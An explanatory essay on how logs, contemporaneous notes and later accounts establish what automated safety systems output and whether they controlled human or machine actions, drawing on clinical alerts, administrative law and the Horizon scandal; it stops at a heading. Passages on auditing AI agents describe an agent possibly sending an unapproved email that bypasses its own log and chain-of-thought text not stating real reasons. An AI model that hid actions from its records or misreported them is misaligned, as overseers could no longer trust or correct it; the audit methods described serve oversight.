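# Contemporaneous and retrospective records of automated safety decisions

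## What is recorded when an automated system takes part in a decision

Hospitals, airlines, carmakers and software companies use automated systems in decisions about safety. These systems may warn a doctor about a dose, tell a pilot to climb, brake a car, or stop a program from deleting files. A system's *automated output* is whatever it produces: an alert, a score, a recommendation, a command or a block. After an accident or a complaint, somebody has to establish what the output was and what people or machines did with it.

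A person or a machine makes a *contemporaneous record* during the decision or immediately after it, before anyone knows the outcome. A *retrospective account* is a description of the decision that a person or a system gives later, usually after the outcome is known. Investigators use both, and often simulations or reruns of the system, to build a *reconstruction*, which is their own version of events.

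Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep the material that went into a decision and the result, but less often record which rule someone applied, to what material, and with what limits. Brandes does not measure how common this is, but logs of medical alerts, whose entries researchers have counted, have a similar gap between the material and the result.

### One alert, six events

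In an invented case, a hospital doctor places an order at 14:02 for the standard dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The prescribing software reads that morning's blood test, finds weak kidney function, and shows her an alert recommending a lower dose. She clicks "will review chart", signs the order unchanged and goes to her next patient. Two days later, a second blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are failing.

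A full record of this decision would hold six events.

| Event | In the gentamicin case | How it usually enters a record |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The order and the blood result that the software read | Automatically |
| Output | The alert, its recommended dose, and the version of the rule behind it | Automatically, if the designers log the version too |
| Delivery | The alert's appearance on this doctor's screen | Automatically, if the designers log display or opening |
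| Reason | Why she kept the standard dose | Only if she selects or writes one |
| Action | The signed order | Automatically |
| Outcome | The second blood test | The laboratory stores the result; someone has to connect it to the alert |

Her decision to sign anyway is an *override*, a human action that rejects or reverses an automated output. Most of the rest would be in an *audit log*, an automatically written, time-stamped list of what a system and its users did. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, call this passive recording, because a mechanism captures the event without anyone's help. Active recording needs a person to supply what the mechanism cannot capture, and the paper's example is the reason behind a user's action.

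Standards for medical software divide the recording between the program and its users in the same way. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) has a practice guideline for programs that monitor patients' radiation doses. Whenever a user changes the data by hand, the program must log the account, the date and time, and the nature of the change. The program must also let users document that they have acknowledged, reviewed or followed up each alert. For this, the guideline recommends a status flag and a space for free-text notes, which a person has to write.

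Designers can easily overlook the need to record whether anyone opened an alert, since they may assume that every alert sent is read. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* describes a test of this assumption on 799 medication alerts that did not interrupt physicians' work. The physicians the alerts were addressed to opened 627 of them, and immediate action followed in 208 cases. When the researchers also counted alerts opened by staff or covering physicians, they found signs of action by the end of the next day for another 330. They found none for the remaining 261. Without a record of openings, nobody could distinguish an alert that a physician read and set aside from one she never saw.

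These logs recorded events automatically, but nobody had used them for research before, and many of the variables had no clear documentation. To work out what these variables meant, a physician had to perform actions on a simulated patient while a data manager watched what appeared in the log.

Requiring users to choose a reason from a list ensures that every override has a recorded reason, but users must fit their reason to the options available. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert fired 1,243 times, and users overrode it 742 times, choosing a reason from a list each time. The most common choices were "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" (283), "will review chart" (188) and "will discuss with patient" (179). These are plans, and selecting one does not establish that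 anyone carried it out. Users also typed 98 free-text comments, in which they disagreed with the recommendation, reported that the patient could not tolerate the drug, left the matter to another physician, or complained about the disruption to their work. The study's tally of override reasons has no separate item for any of these.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) recommend that organisations log inputs, outputs, and what the system showed its users and how. They also recommend documenting the human steps and recording what followed from the decision. Above all, they want records of what actually happens, because daily practice drifts from written procedure. For example, a hospital policy that requires a pharmacist to check every override is not evidence that a pharmacist checked a particular one.

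The recipient of an output can also be another machine. Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can take actions through other software, had placed the gentamicin order. No colleague could have asked it face to face for its reasons, but it might have left a *chain of thought*, the text a language model writes as it works towards an answer or an action. That text is contemporaneous, but it may not give the real reason. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) sets out what an agent's trace of a task should contain: the relevant state of the world at each decision point, the options the agent considered and took, with justifications, and the results it observed. Recording the rejected options is useful because an override log normally holds only the chosen one. The paper leaves open how much a trace should record, partly because those giving and receiving an account may disagree about what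 is relevant.

### From the live log to the simulation

Records of the gentamicin decision could be made at different times. The software logs the alert and the signature as they happen. At 14:20 the doctor might type a note saying that the infection is severe, that she is giving the standard dose for now, and that the kidneys should be rechecked tomorrow. She might instead write that note two days later, after the second blood test. An investigator might interview her in the spring about what she remembers. Or the hospital might simulate the decision by entering the same order and blood result into the software to see what alert appears.

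Medical standards use time to define the early part of this range. The General Medical Council's *Annex* of extracts from its standards for UK doctors defines contemporaneous as making records at the same time as the events, "or as soon as possible afterwards". The Royal College of Physicians' *Generic medical record keeping standards* add that staff should write the entry before they go off duty, and that a late entry should give both the time of the event and the delay. However, if a patient collapsed at 14:10, a note typed at 14:20 could meet both standards even though its writer already knew that something had gone wrong. The definition of a contemporaneous record therefore has to mention the outcome as well as the time.

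To judge these records, a reader needs to know when they were written. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) calls for the times of both observation and storage to be captured automatically and set by an external standard. Brandes proposes a software check that flags any decision record created more than a set time after the decision (24 hours by default), but notes that the timestamp can be false, like any other statement in the record.

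A contemporaneous record can be false, because the term describes only when the record was made. Both the General Medical Council and the European Medicines Agency list accuracy as a separate requirement. If the doctor had no intention of opening the chart, her click was already false at 14:02, without any later edit. Logs of AI agents raise the same problem. *Hearsay* (2026) describes examiners who read a ledger kept outside the agent's own software, but most of what they cited from it was the agent's own words. Such an entry is good evidence that the agent produced the words, but no evidence that they were true.

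Late accounts can be accurate, but as Brandes notes, a reader cannot tell an honest late record from a *post hoc rationalisation*, a reason someone gives afterwards for a decision but did not act on at the time. The doctor who writes about the severe infection two days later may be reporting what she thought at 14:02 or, possibly without knowing it, what she now wishes she had thought.

A reconstruction is hard to place on this scale because it is made later but may use data recorded at the time. When the hospital reruns the software on the order and blood result stored at 14:02, it draws a retrospective conclusion from contemporaneous inputs. The rerun's reliability also depends on how closely the software matches the version the doctor used, and the supplier may have updated the dosing rule since then.

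### Records from a system and records about it

The software and its users produce everything in the table above while the system is in use. Chappidi and colleagues call such material records *from* a system, which describe how the system actually functioned. Records *about* a system cover how an organisation commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it, and include risk assessments, test data, specifications and training manuals.

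In the gentamicin case, the records about the system might include the minutes of the committee that set the kidney-function threshold, the supplier's test results, and a memo approving the change from a hard block that would have stopped the order to a warning that doctors can dismiss. None of this appears in the log for 14:02. If the committee had chosen a bad threshold, the log would still show the software working as its designers intended.

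Reading only one kind of record can lead to misplaced blame. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records may suggest that a problem lies somewhere it does not. Here, the log alone suggests that the fault lies with a doctor who dismissed a warning, but the memo might show that managers knew doctors dismissed most warnings of this type and approved the change anyway. Cobbe and colleagues modelled their framework on English administrative law, in which courts mostly review how a decision was made rather than whether it was right. They therefore want records from commissioning and model building as well as from use and later investigation. They also coin the term "unwitting opacity" for when those responsible never thought to record the organisational part of the process.

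Keeping everything threatens the privacy of patients and staff, and an investigator who receives too much may miss what matters. Which records to keep depends on who is likely to ask for them. A court assigning liability will want different records than an engineer fixing the threshold will.

The distinction between contemporaneous and retrospective records also applies to records about a system. A risk assessment is contemporaneous with the decision to launch if managers signed it before launch, but retrospective if they wrote it after the patient's kidneys failed, even if it is an official document.

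### What happened, why, and who or what decided

Audit logs are most useful when an investigator wants to know the sequence of events, such as that an alert appeared, the doctor clicked, and the order went through. But even a complete list of clicks may not show why the doctor kept the dose.

Asking why the doctor made a decision can mean asking what moved the doctor or whether it was a good ground for the decision. Brandes separates these questions. A record has *fidelity* if what it states about the decision is true, including the grounds on which someone made it. Fidelity is independent of the decision's *merits*, meaning whether it was right. A faithful record of a bad reason is worth having because it lets a reviewer find the mistake.

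Establishing who or what decided is even harder. An automated output exercised *control of an action* if the person or machine would have acted differently without it. Suppose instead that the doctor lowers the dose after seeing the alert. The alert controlled her action if she had missed the blood test, but not if she had already read it and was about to lower the dose anyway. The log is identical in both cases, so telling them apart takes some causal test, not just a closer reading of the entries.

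Records of human approval have the same problem. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm that promises that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's chat window logs a confirmation under an employee's name. The log establishes that something happened in the interface under that account, but not what the employee understood. The log would be the same if the employee had approved the email without reading it.

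In a system with many steps, even a careful causal test may leave more than one defensible answer to which step caused the outcome. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows that "the step that settled the outcome" and "the step whose own action made the difference" can be different parts of one system. The paper also shows that what the provider recorded limits which of the two anyone can test afterwards.

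### Integrity and completeness

All of this assumes that the record has *integrity*, meaning that nobody has altered its entries, and *completeness*, meaning that no entry that should exist is missing. Some regulators use the words differently. The European Medicines Agency, for example, uses "data integrity" as a broader term that includes completeness, accuracy and several other qualities.

Integrity fails if, after the second blood test, someone with access to the hospital's database changes "will review chart" to "discussed with kidney specialist" without leaving a trace. The record is then falsified even though no entry is missing. An audit trail that keeps the old value, new value, user and time would expose the change.

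To illustrate completeness, Zhao returns to the firm with the email agent. The agent's log is digitally signed, and each entry includes a fingerprint computed from the previous one, so a later edit to a single entry would break the chain. The log passes every check. It lists three emails with attachments sent outside the firm, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent one by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

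Checking the agent's log could not have revealed the fourth email. Zhao proves this by comparing two histories, one in which the agent sent only approved emails and one in which it also sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. The logs are identical, so any test that reads only the log must give the same result for both and cannot safely certify either. Telling the histories apart requires a second record that the agent does not write. *Hearsay* applies this idea by comparing an agent's record with an outside ledger. Items in the ledger but not in the record are omissions, while items in the record that never passed through the ledger are fabrications or rewrites.

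Auditors also need to be careful about inferring violations from gaps in the record. In another of Zhao's examples, an email has no matching approval, but the firm lost the approval server's log for that hour during a storage migration. The approval may never have existed, or it may have been lost with the log, so the surviving records don't justify reporting that the employee breached policy. Zhao would have the auditor return a verdict of undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failure.

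## Legal and theoretical arguments for reasons given at the time

Courts reviewing a government decision, such as approving a road or refusing someone housing, often find that the department's written reasons are poor or missing and that its lawyers now offer better ones. American and English judges mostly refuse to uphold the decision on the new reasons, because they want public bodies to answer for what they decided and why. This argument does not depend on memory being unreliable. A separate argument, from evidence law, is that a record made at the time is more likely to be true than a later account.

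### American law: the grounds the agency relied on

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an order on the reorganisation of a utility holding company. While the Commission, which regulates American securities markets, was considering successive plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its roughly 159,000 preferred shares. The final plan would have converted these into more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. The Commission found no fraud, but it held that managers had a duty not to trade during a reorganisation and made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest. It claimed to be applying principles that courts had already established.

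The courts had established no such principle, so before the Supreme Court the Commission instead defended its order by citing its long experience of how much power managers hold in a reorganisation. The Court accepted that the Commission might have based a rule on that experience, but the Commission had not done so. A court must judge an agency's order on the grounds on which the agency acted, so the order could not stand.

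Justice Frankfurter, who wrote the opinion, derived this rule from the division of powers. Congress had asked the Commission, not the judges, to decide what was fair to investors. A court that upheld the order on a policy judgement the Commission had never made would be making that judgement itself. Appeal courts are less strict with lower courts and affirm a correct result even if the judge gave the wrong reason. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that courts also uphold Acts of Congress on grounds Congress never stated, and argues that the stricter rule for agencies must rest on more than distrust of their lawyers.

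An agency can still reach the same result under the rule. The Commission reconsidered the case, based a new order on its experience and the statute, and again denied the managers their shares in the new company. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that order in 1947. Justice Black had complained in his 1943 dissent that the Court was only making the Commission use "more words". He was right about the outcome, but the new order explained how managers could exploit a reorganisation, and the managers' lawyers could dispute that explanation.

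Unlike the Commission, the Secretary of Transportation in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) had given no reasons for his decision. Federal law barred him from funding a road through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. He approved a six-lane motorway through a park in Memphis without explaining why no other route would do. When residents and conservation groups sued, the government produced affidavits, written for the case, to show that he had made the decision himself and had good grounds for it. Two lower courts relied on the affidavits, but the Supreme Court called them post hoc rationalisations and ordered a review based on the full file that the Secretary had before him when he decided.

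The Court recognised that the file might not show what the Secretary had considered. It therefore allowed the trial judge to question the officials involved, which courts usually avoid, or to accept a late explanation from the Secretary and read it critically. If the officials had recorded findings at the time, the challengers would have needed strong evidence of bad faith to have those officials questioned. Reasons recorded at the time therefore protect the decision-maker as well as the people affected.

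The Court applied the rule more strictly in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, a programme that temporarily protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. In September 2017 Acting Secretary Duke ended it solely on the ground that it was unlawful. A district court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to supply a fuller one. Nine months after the original decision, her successor, Secretary Nielsen, issued a memorandum that left the decision in place and added reasons, including that the programme was at least legally doubtful and that Congress should make such policies.

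The Court said the department could either elaborate on Duke's reason or make a new decision, with new reasons and any procedures that required. Nielsen had declined to make a new decision, so the Court disregarded every reason absent from Duke's memorandum. It argued that people can respond properly to a decision only if they know the reasons in time, and that late reasons change what is in dispute during a lawsuit. Requiring reasons at the time also gives the public some confidence that those reasons are not just convenient positions for litigation.

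Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting on this point, thought the rule excluded only justifications that lawyers offered afterwards, whereas Nielsen was the official in charge. The majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". Kavanaugh also expected the department to relabel Nielsen's memorandum as a new decision, so the ruling would achieve little except delay. Margulies (2020), in *The DACA Case*, considers the majority's reading of *Chenery* broad and describes the rule as allowing an agency "one bite at the apple". An agency can still give new reasons by making a new decision, as the Commission did after 1943.

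### English law: late reasons as an exception

English courts start from a similar rule but leave more room for exceptions. The Court of Appeal decided the leading case, *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, in 1995. A man who had moved from Greece applied to the council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his account, received no reply, and refused him, saying he had made himself homeless intentionally. After he challenged the refusal, the council filed an affidavit saying the "true" reason was that he had accommodation available in Greece. The court would not let the council change its reasons.

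*Ermakov* allows courts to admit late evidence that clarifies the original reasons and, in exceptional cases, evidence that corrects or adds to them. UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) describes how the Court of Appeal applied this to a planning dispute. A council had approved 25 houses where its policy allowed "no more than about 12", and in its formal reasons it wrongly treated the scheme as complying with that policy. In court, the council produced evidence that everyone on the committee had known about the limit. The trial judge believed this evidence, but the Court of Appeal held that the official record of the meeting should prevail.

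Clarifying a reason can be hard to distinguish from adding one. CASCAIDr's *Islington London Borough Council ex parte Bibi* (2017) summarises a 1996 housing case in which the council described its affidavit as mere "elucidation and confirmation". The court found that the affidavit added materially to the original reasons and rejected it. Two years later, another court accepted a late affidavit from a local authority. However, CASCAIDr's *Northamptonshire County Council, ex parte W* (2017) notes that a court may refuse late reasons even when it is confident they are the original ones.

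In *Ermakov* and the planning case, the councils asked judges to believe that the councils' own written reasons had been wrong. Holding the councils to those reasons makes sense if the aim is to give people a fixed explanation that they can challenge, but less sense if the aim is to find out why officials acted, because an honest correction would then help. In practice these courts test the reasons that an authority gave, which may differ from the reasons its officials had.

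The gentamicin case shows how much a recorded reason can differ from the actual one. Hospitals do not defend individual prescriptions under these rules, but one that did would have to justify the standard dose by the reason the doctor clicked, "will review chart", even if she had been thinking about the severity of the infection.

### Records against recollection

American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied its contents, "at or near the time" of the event it describes, and the organisation must have kept such records as a regular practice. The usual justification is that organisations check these records, depend on them, and employ people whose job is to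 get them right. A judge can still exclude a record if the opposing side shows that its source or method of preparation is untrustworthy.

A statement made soon after an event is not automatically admissible. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a train driver gave a statement two days after a collision at a level crossing and died before the trial. The railway offered the statement as a business record, but the Supreme Court excluded it because such statements helped the railway to fight lawsuits rather than to run trains.

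Mr Justice Leggatt, an English judge, made a more general case for documents in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), in which a Portuguese company sued its bank over investment losses. He drew on psychological research to argue that people rewrite their memories whenever they recall them. He thought litigation makes this worse because witnesses have a stake in one version of events and repeatedly reread statements that lawyers helped them draft. He concluded that a judge in a commercial case should place little or no reliance on what witnesses remember of meetings and conversations, and should base findings on documents and on known or probable facts. He still considered cross-examination useful, mainly for testing what the documents mean.

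Some judges began to treat this advice as a general rule, and the Court of Appeal corrected them in *Kogan v Martin* (2019). Julia Kogan claimed that she had co-written the screenplay of *Florence Foster Jenkins* with her former partner, Nicholas Martin. The trial judge relied on *Gestmin* and found that Martin was the sole author, but the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial. It held that judges must make findings on all the evidence, including testimony, even though memory is fallible. The couple had lived together during much of the writing, so nobody should have expected documents to cover every conversation about the script. At the retrial in 2021, a different judge found that Kogan was a joint author and awarded her a 20 per cent share.

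*Kogan* is relevant to safety decisions because people in control rooms and on hospital wards also do much of their work by talking. If a nurse tells a doctor that an alarm is faulty, the log may record the alarm and the doctor's dismissal of it but not the conversation.

### Reasons written for show, and decisions with poor notes

Reasons written at the time of a decision can be incomplete. Frankfurter's opinion in *Chenery* requires agencies to disclose their grounds. Nine days before the Court published it, he explained in a private letter to the Chief Justice that he had made one point "by innuendo rather than explicitly", because the Commission might otherwise take it as a hint to issue a regulation (Frankfurter, 1943). The letter gives no cause to doubt the opinion's stated grounds, but it shows that the opinion was worded partly for a reason its readers could not see.

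Generative AI makes it much easier to produce reasons that nobody held. Nevada's employment department planned to use a Google service to draft rulings on unemployment benefits, and expected this to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. The software would read the hearing transcript and evidence, then recommend an outcome with its own analysis. A human referee would sign or revise the draft, and the department would investigate any disagreement.

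Such a draft would exist before the referee signed, so it would satisfy a requirement that reasons be contemporaneous. But if the referee signed without thinking about the case, the draft would not contain the referee's reasons. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, argues that in many cases a human should have to work out the reasons and express them in response to the applicant's arguments. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as ticketing a driver caught on camera running a red light.

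A defender of the Nevada plan might compare the software to a clerk who drafts opinions for a judge. Pasquale replies that a language model only predicts words and has no experience of what a refusal does to somebody. This argument depends on a disputed view of what such models do, and better models could weaken it. He also replies that some laws require the decision-maker to consider the case personally, an argument that does not depend on the technology.

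His example is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider the representations people had made, but he relied on a summary of them. The judges held that he had to know the contents of the representations and form his own view, so even an accurate summary by a human assistant would not have been enough.

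This duty is difficult to enforce. In a later Australian case the submissions ran to more than 700 pages, and Pasquale accepts that a minister need not read every page as long as he considers the core arguments. Pasquale also discusses the law professor Adam Samaha's proposal for "thoughtfulness audits" of officials. Samaha himself had doubts about it, because auditors would have to define rubber-stamping, prove it and pay for the search. American courts put more weight on the explanation than on the thinking behind it, so an unread but well-written draft would be harder to challenge there. *Overton Park* also shields officials from questioning when findings accompany the decision, and a referee who signed an AI draft unread might claim that protection.

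A sound decision can have poor notes. In *Overton Park*, Justice Blackmun attributed the sketchy file to the project's history, since several officials had worked on it over more than a decade and Congress had changed the law partway through. Justice Black, dissenting in *Chenery*, warned that demanding detailed findings could trap agencies in "a quagmire of minutiae". In administrative law, the court sends a poorly explained decision back to the agency, which may try again, because poor reasons do not prove that the decision was wrong.

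In safety cases, it is often too late to retake the decision because the patient has already received the dose or the car has already crashed. If investigators then refused to hear late reasons, they would lose information without gaining a better decision. It makes more sense to hear the late account, record when the person gave it, and compare it with any evidence that survives from the time of the decision.

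### The Horizon cases

The Post Office Horizon cases are a harder problem for the reliability argument, because many of the people who disputed the automatic record were right. Horizon was an accounting system, built by Fujitsu, that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. It recorded transactions as they happened and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran it. By 2015 prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, had obtained more than 900 convictions in cases involving Horizon data.

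In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. One appeared in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. A user tried to enter a delivery of £8,000 in cash, the screen froze, and she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the accounts showed £24,000 that the branch had never received. Every entry was automatic and timestamped. Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, so the records' integrity was in doubt as well as their accuracy.

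Fujitsu kept a contemporaneous log of known errors in the system, which could have cast doubt on the system's records. The Post Office failed to disclose such material to many of the people it prosecuted. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

English law made it harder for defendants to challenge the figures. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this burdensome and recommended repealing the section, which Parliament did in 1999. Courts then applied a common-law presumption that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A sub-postmaster could rarely supply that evidence, because Fujitsu and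 the Post Office held it. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change the presumption, which still applied in the criminal courts of England and Wales.

The arguments for contemporaneous records do not justify such a presumption, because they concern human memory. A person's note from the time is usually better than the same person's memory a year later, which may have faded or shifted towards a convenient version. A faulty program is already faulty when it makes the record, so a prompt entry is no more accurate than a late one. An investigator needs evidence from outside the program to check the entry, such as a cash count, a delivery receipt or the error log. The sub-postmasters' testimony should have counted too, as *Kogan* later confirmed for witnesses in general.

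### Accountability and reviewable processes

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives a broader explanation of why the timing and content of records matter. As Cobbe and colleagues summarise it, accountability is a relationship in which an actor gives an account to a forum that can discuss it and impose consequences. Bovens distinguishes five kinds of relationship: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. After a wrong dose, for example, a court, a regulator and the doctor's colleagues could each demand an account, and the doctor, the hospital and the software supplier could each owe one.

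Bovens's analysis helps explain the objection to late reasons. If an actor can revise its account after hearing the forum's questions, as the department tried to do in *Regents*, the forum never has a settled account to judge. Even a fixed account is inadequate if the forum cannot examine it properly. Horizon's figures did not change to suit the prosecution, yet the courts could not examine them properly because they lacked the error log.

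Cobbe and colleagues modelled their reviewability framework on English administrative law. The framework relies on the fact that public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, which *Ermakov* can obscure. Judges can still ask whether a decision-maker considered everything relevant, ignored what was irrelevant, avoided the appearance of bias, and made the decision themselves. Cobbe and colleagues apply this approach to automated decisions in both public and private organisations, but do not hold private firms to the public sector's legal standards. A reviewer could check which factors the designers selected, what data they trained the model on, what inputs it received in a particular case, and how a person used the result, all without an explanation of the model's internal workings.

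At every stage, from commissioning to investigation, the people responsible should record information that is accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the forum likely to demand an account. Cobbe and colleagues leave organisations to decide how to build such records, and Horizon shows how much depends on their accuracy.

Reviewability reduces dependence on written reasons, which a referee can sign without reading. In Nevada, a reviewable process would keep the transcript, the software's draft, the referee's changes, and the time between opening the draft and signing it. If the referee signed a long ruling after a few seconds, a reviewer would have good reason to suspect that nobody had read it. The reviewer would still not know whether the referee would have decided the claim differently without the draft.

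## How a record can show that an automated output controlled an action

To show that an automated output controlled an action, an investigator has to infer what would have happened without the output, because a log records only what happened. That takes evidence that the output came before the action, that it reached whoever acted, and that it changed what they did. Ordinary logs are often good evidence of timing and delivery, but they rarely show what the person would have done without the output.

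### Timing and delivery

Timing can show that an automated output did not control an action. If the doctor in the gentamicin case had lowered the dose at 14:01 and the alert had appeared at 14:02, the alert could not have been her reason. Both times must come from the same clock, or from clocks whose difference the investigator knows, because an error of two minutes would reverse the order of these events.

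The timing of an alert cannot establish that it controlled an action, partly because logs record actions rather than decisions. The doctor might have decided on a lower dose at the bedside at 13:50 and signed the order at 14:03. The 14:02 alert would then have come after her decision, but the log would show only that it came before her signature.

A system can also affect an action without producing any output. A doctor who knows that the software blocks high doses may order a lower one to avoid the block. No output controlled her order, but she would have ordered a higher dose if the hospital had never installed the software.

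An alert that a doctor never opened cannot have changed the doctor's order, unless the doctor learned of it another way, such as from a nurse. Delivery is easier to trace when the output goes straight to a machine. For example, some flight recorders store automatic trim commands, which adjust an aircraft's tail, separately from the pilots' own.

### Why agreement is not enough

A doctor who orders the recommended dose may have planned to do so anyway. If she instead responds to the alert by prescribing a different antibiotic, the log could record an override even though the alert changed the prescription.

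The rate at which final actions match an automated output does not show how often the output changed what staff did. In a hypothetical example, two hospital units each log 1,000 decisions, and in each unit 940 of the final actions match the software's output. Staff in both units record their own judgement before they see the output. Whenever that judgement matches the output, the final action does too.

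| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement already matched the output | 900 | 400 |
| Own judgement differed from the output | 100 | 600 |
| Switched to match the output | 40 | 540 |
| Final actions that matched the output | 940 | 940 |
| Share of all decisions that the output changed | 4% | 54% |

The final logs are identical. Without the earlier judgements, the number of changed decisions could be anything from 0, if all 940 judgements already matched the final decisions, to 940, if none did. Asking the staff afterwards would not settle the number, because people often misjudge how much they relied on advice.

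The difference matters most when the software is wrong. Staff in Unit A kept their own judgement in 60 of 100 disagreements, while staff in Unit B did so in 60 of 600. If an update made the software recommend dangerous doses and the staff kept the same habits, Unit A's staff would reject 60 per cent of the recommendations they disagreed with, and Unit B's only 10 per cent. A manager who saw only the 94 per cent agreement in both units would have no warning of this. Unit B's higher rate of deference may still be appropriate, since its staff may be new and the software may have corrected 540 mistakes.

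### Weight of advice

Some judgements are numbers, and people can move part of the way towards the software's answer. Psychologists who study advice measure this movement with a ratio called the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of kidney failure at 20 per cent, sees the software's estimate of 80 per cent, and revises hers to 65 per cent. Her weight of advice is (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 45 / 60 = 0.75, which means she moved three-quarters of the way to the software's estimate. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her original estimate and 1 if she had adopted the software's.

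Calculating this weight requires a log of the doctor's initial estimate, as well as the advice and her final estimate. With advice of 80 and a final estimate of 65, the weight is 0.81 if she started at 0, 0.25 if she started at 60, 0 if she started at 65, and −0.5 if she started at 70 and moved away from the advice.

The formula is undefined when the initial judgement equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. In the 900 Unit A cases where this happened, the output could not have moved the judgement closer to the advice, but it might have made staff more confident or discouraged them from ordering another test.

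For a yes-or-no decision, the weight can only be 0 or 1, so the average weight across disagreements is the share of people who switched, which was 0.4 in Unit A and 0.9 in Unit B. Multiplying that share by how often staff disagreed gives the share of all decisions that changed. This is 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 per cent in Unit A and 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 per cent in Unit B.

### Second looks, comparison groups and reruns

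These figures are right only if the output caused every switch, but people who judge a case twice sometimes change their minds without any advice. Unit A could test for this by having staff judge another 1,000 similar cases twice with the software's output hidden. If 25 of 100 judgements that first differed from the hidden output changed to match it, and none moved away from it, the output would account for only about 15 of the original 40 switches, or 1.5 per cent of decisions instead of 4.

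Writing down a first judgement may also change how much people rely on the output. A doctor who has committed to a figure may defend it, or she may think harder than if the alert had appeared straight away. The unit would then be measuring behaviour under a procedure it does not normally use.

With a comparison group, nobody has to record a first judgement. The software runs on every case but displays its output in only a random half. In Unit B, staff would match about 40 per cent of the hidden outputs and 94 per cent of the displayed ones, so displaying the output would raise agreement by about 54 percentage points. Hospitals may reasonably refuse to hide alerts that could prevent harm, but they can run new software before launch without displaying its outputs and compare those outputs with what staff do.

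An investigator often has to explain a single decision. A comparison group gives only an average, but that average limits how likely it is that the decision depended on the output. For every 1,000 decisions in Unit B, staff would match the output 400 times without seeing it and 940 times after seeing it, so seeing it changed at least 540 decisions to match. It changed at most 600 in this way, because only 600 would not have matched otherwise. Between 57 and 64 per cent of the 940 matching decisions therefore depended on the output. In Unit A, the same calculation gives between 4 and 11 per cent.

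An investigator who knew nothing else about a matching decision would conclude that the output probably controlled it in Unit B and probably did not in Unit A. Evidence about the particular case, such as a note written at the bedside, could reverse either conclusion.

When a machine received the automated output, an engineer can rerun its decision without that output. Suppose an AI agent lowered a dose after receiving an alert. The engineer restores the agent to its state just before the alert, deletes the alert and lets the agent continue. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so she needs many runs with the alert and many without it. If the agent lowers the dose in 95 of 100 runs with the alert and in 20 of 100 without it, the alert made a large difference. The test requires the same model version and all the other inputs the agent had received. It does not work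 on people, because they remember the case and may know how it ended.

### SCHUFA: a score that banks follow

European courts have faced a similar question under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can argue that the article does not apply because a human took the final step, so judges have to consider how much that human contributed.

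In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, one company produced a credit score and another made the final decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments, and banks use its scores when they decide on loans. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision. According to the wording reproduced by Michalsons, a law firm, this applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or end a contract with the person.

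Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, explains that the CJEU relied on the referring German court's description of how banks used the scores and did not investigate this itself. The German court said that banks drew strongly on the scores and that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

Like 94 per cent agreement, a high refusal rate would not be enough to establish control, because a bank might have refused the same applicants after reading their bank statements. The German court went further and said that the score led to the refusals. A bank that disputed this would need its own evidence, which could be the judgements its staff made before seeing the scores, or a comparison of refusals with and without the scores.

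The CJEU also had a reason not to demand such proof for each loan. As Verfassungsblog notes, the right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision depends on Article 22, so applicants would have lost protection if the article had not covered the score. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judgment covers banks whose staff take part in lending decisions but almost always follow the score. The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

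### Uber and Ola: whether human review was real

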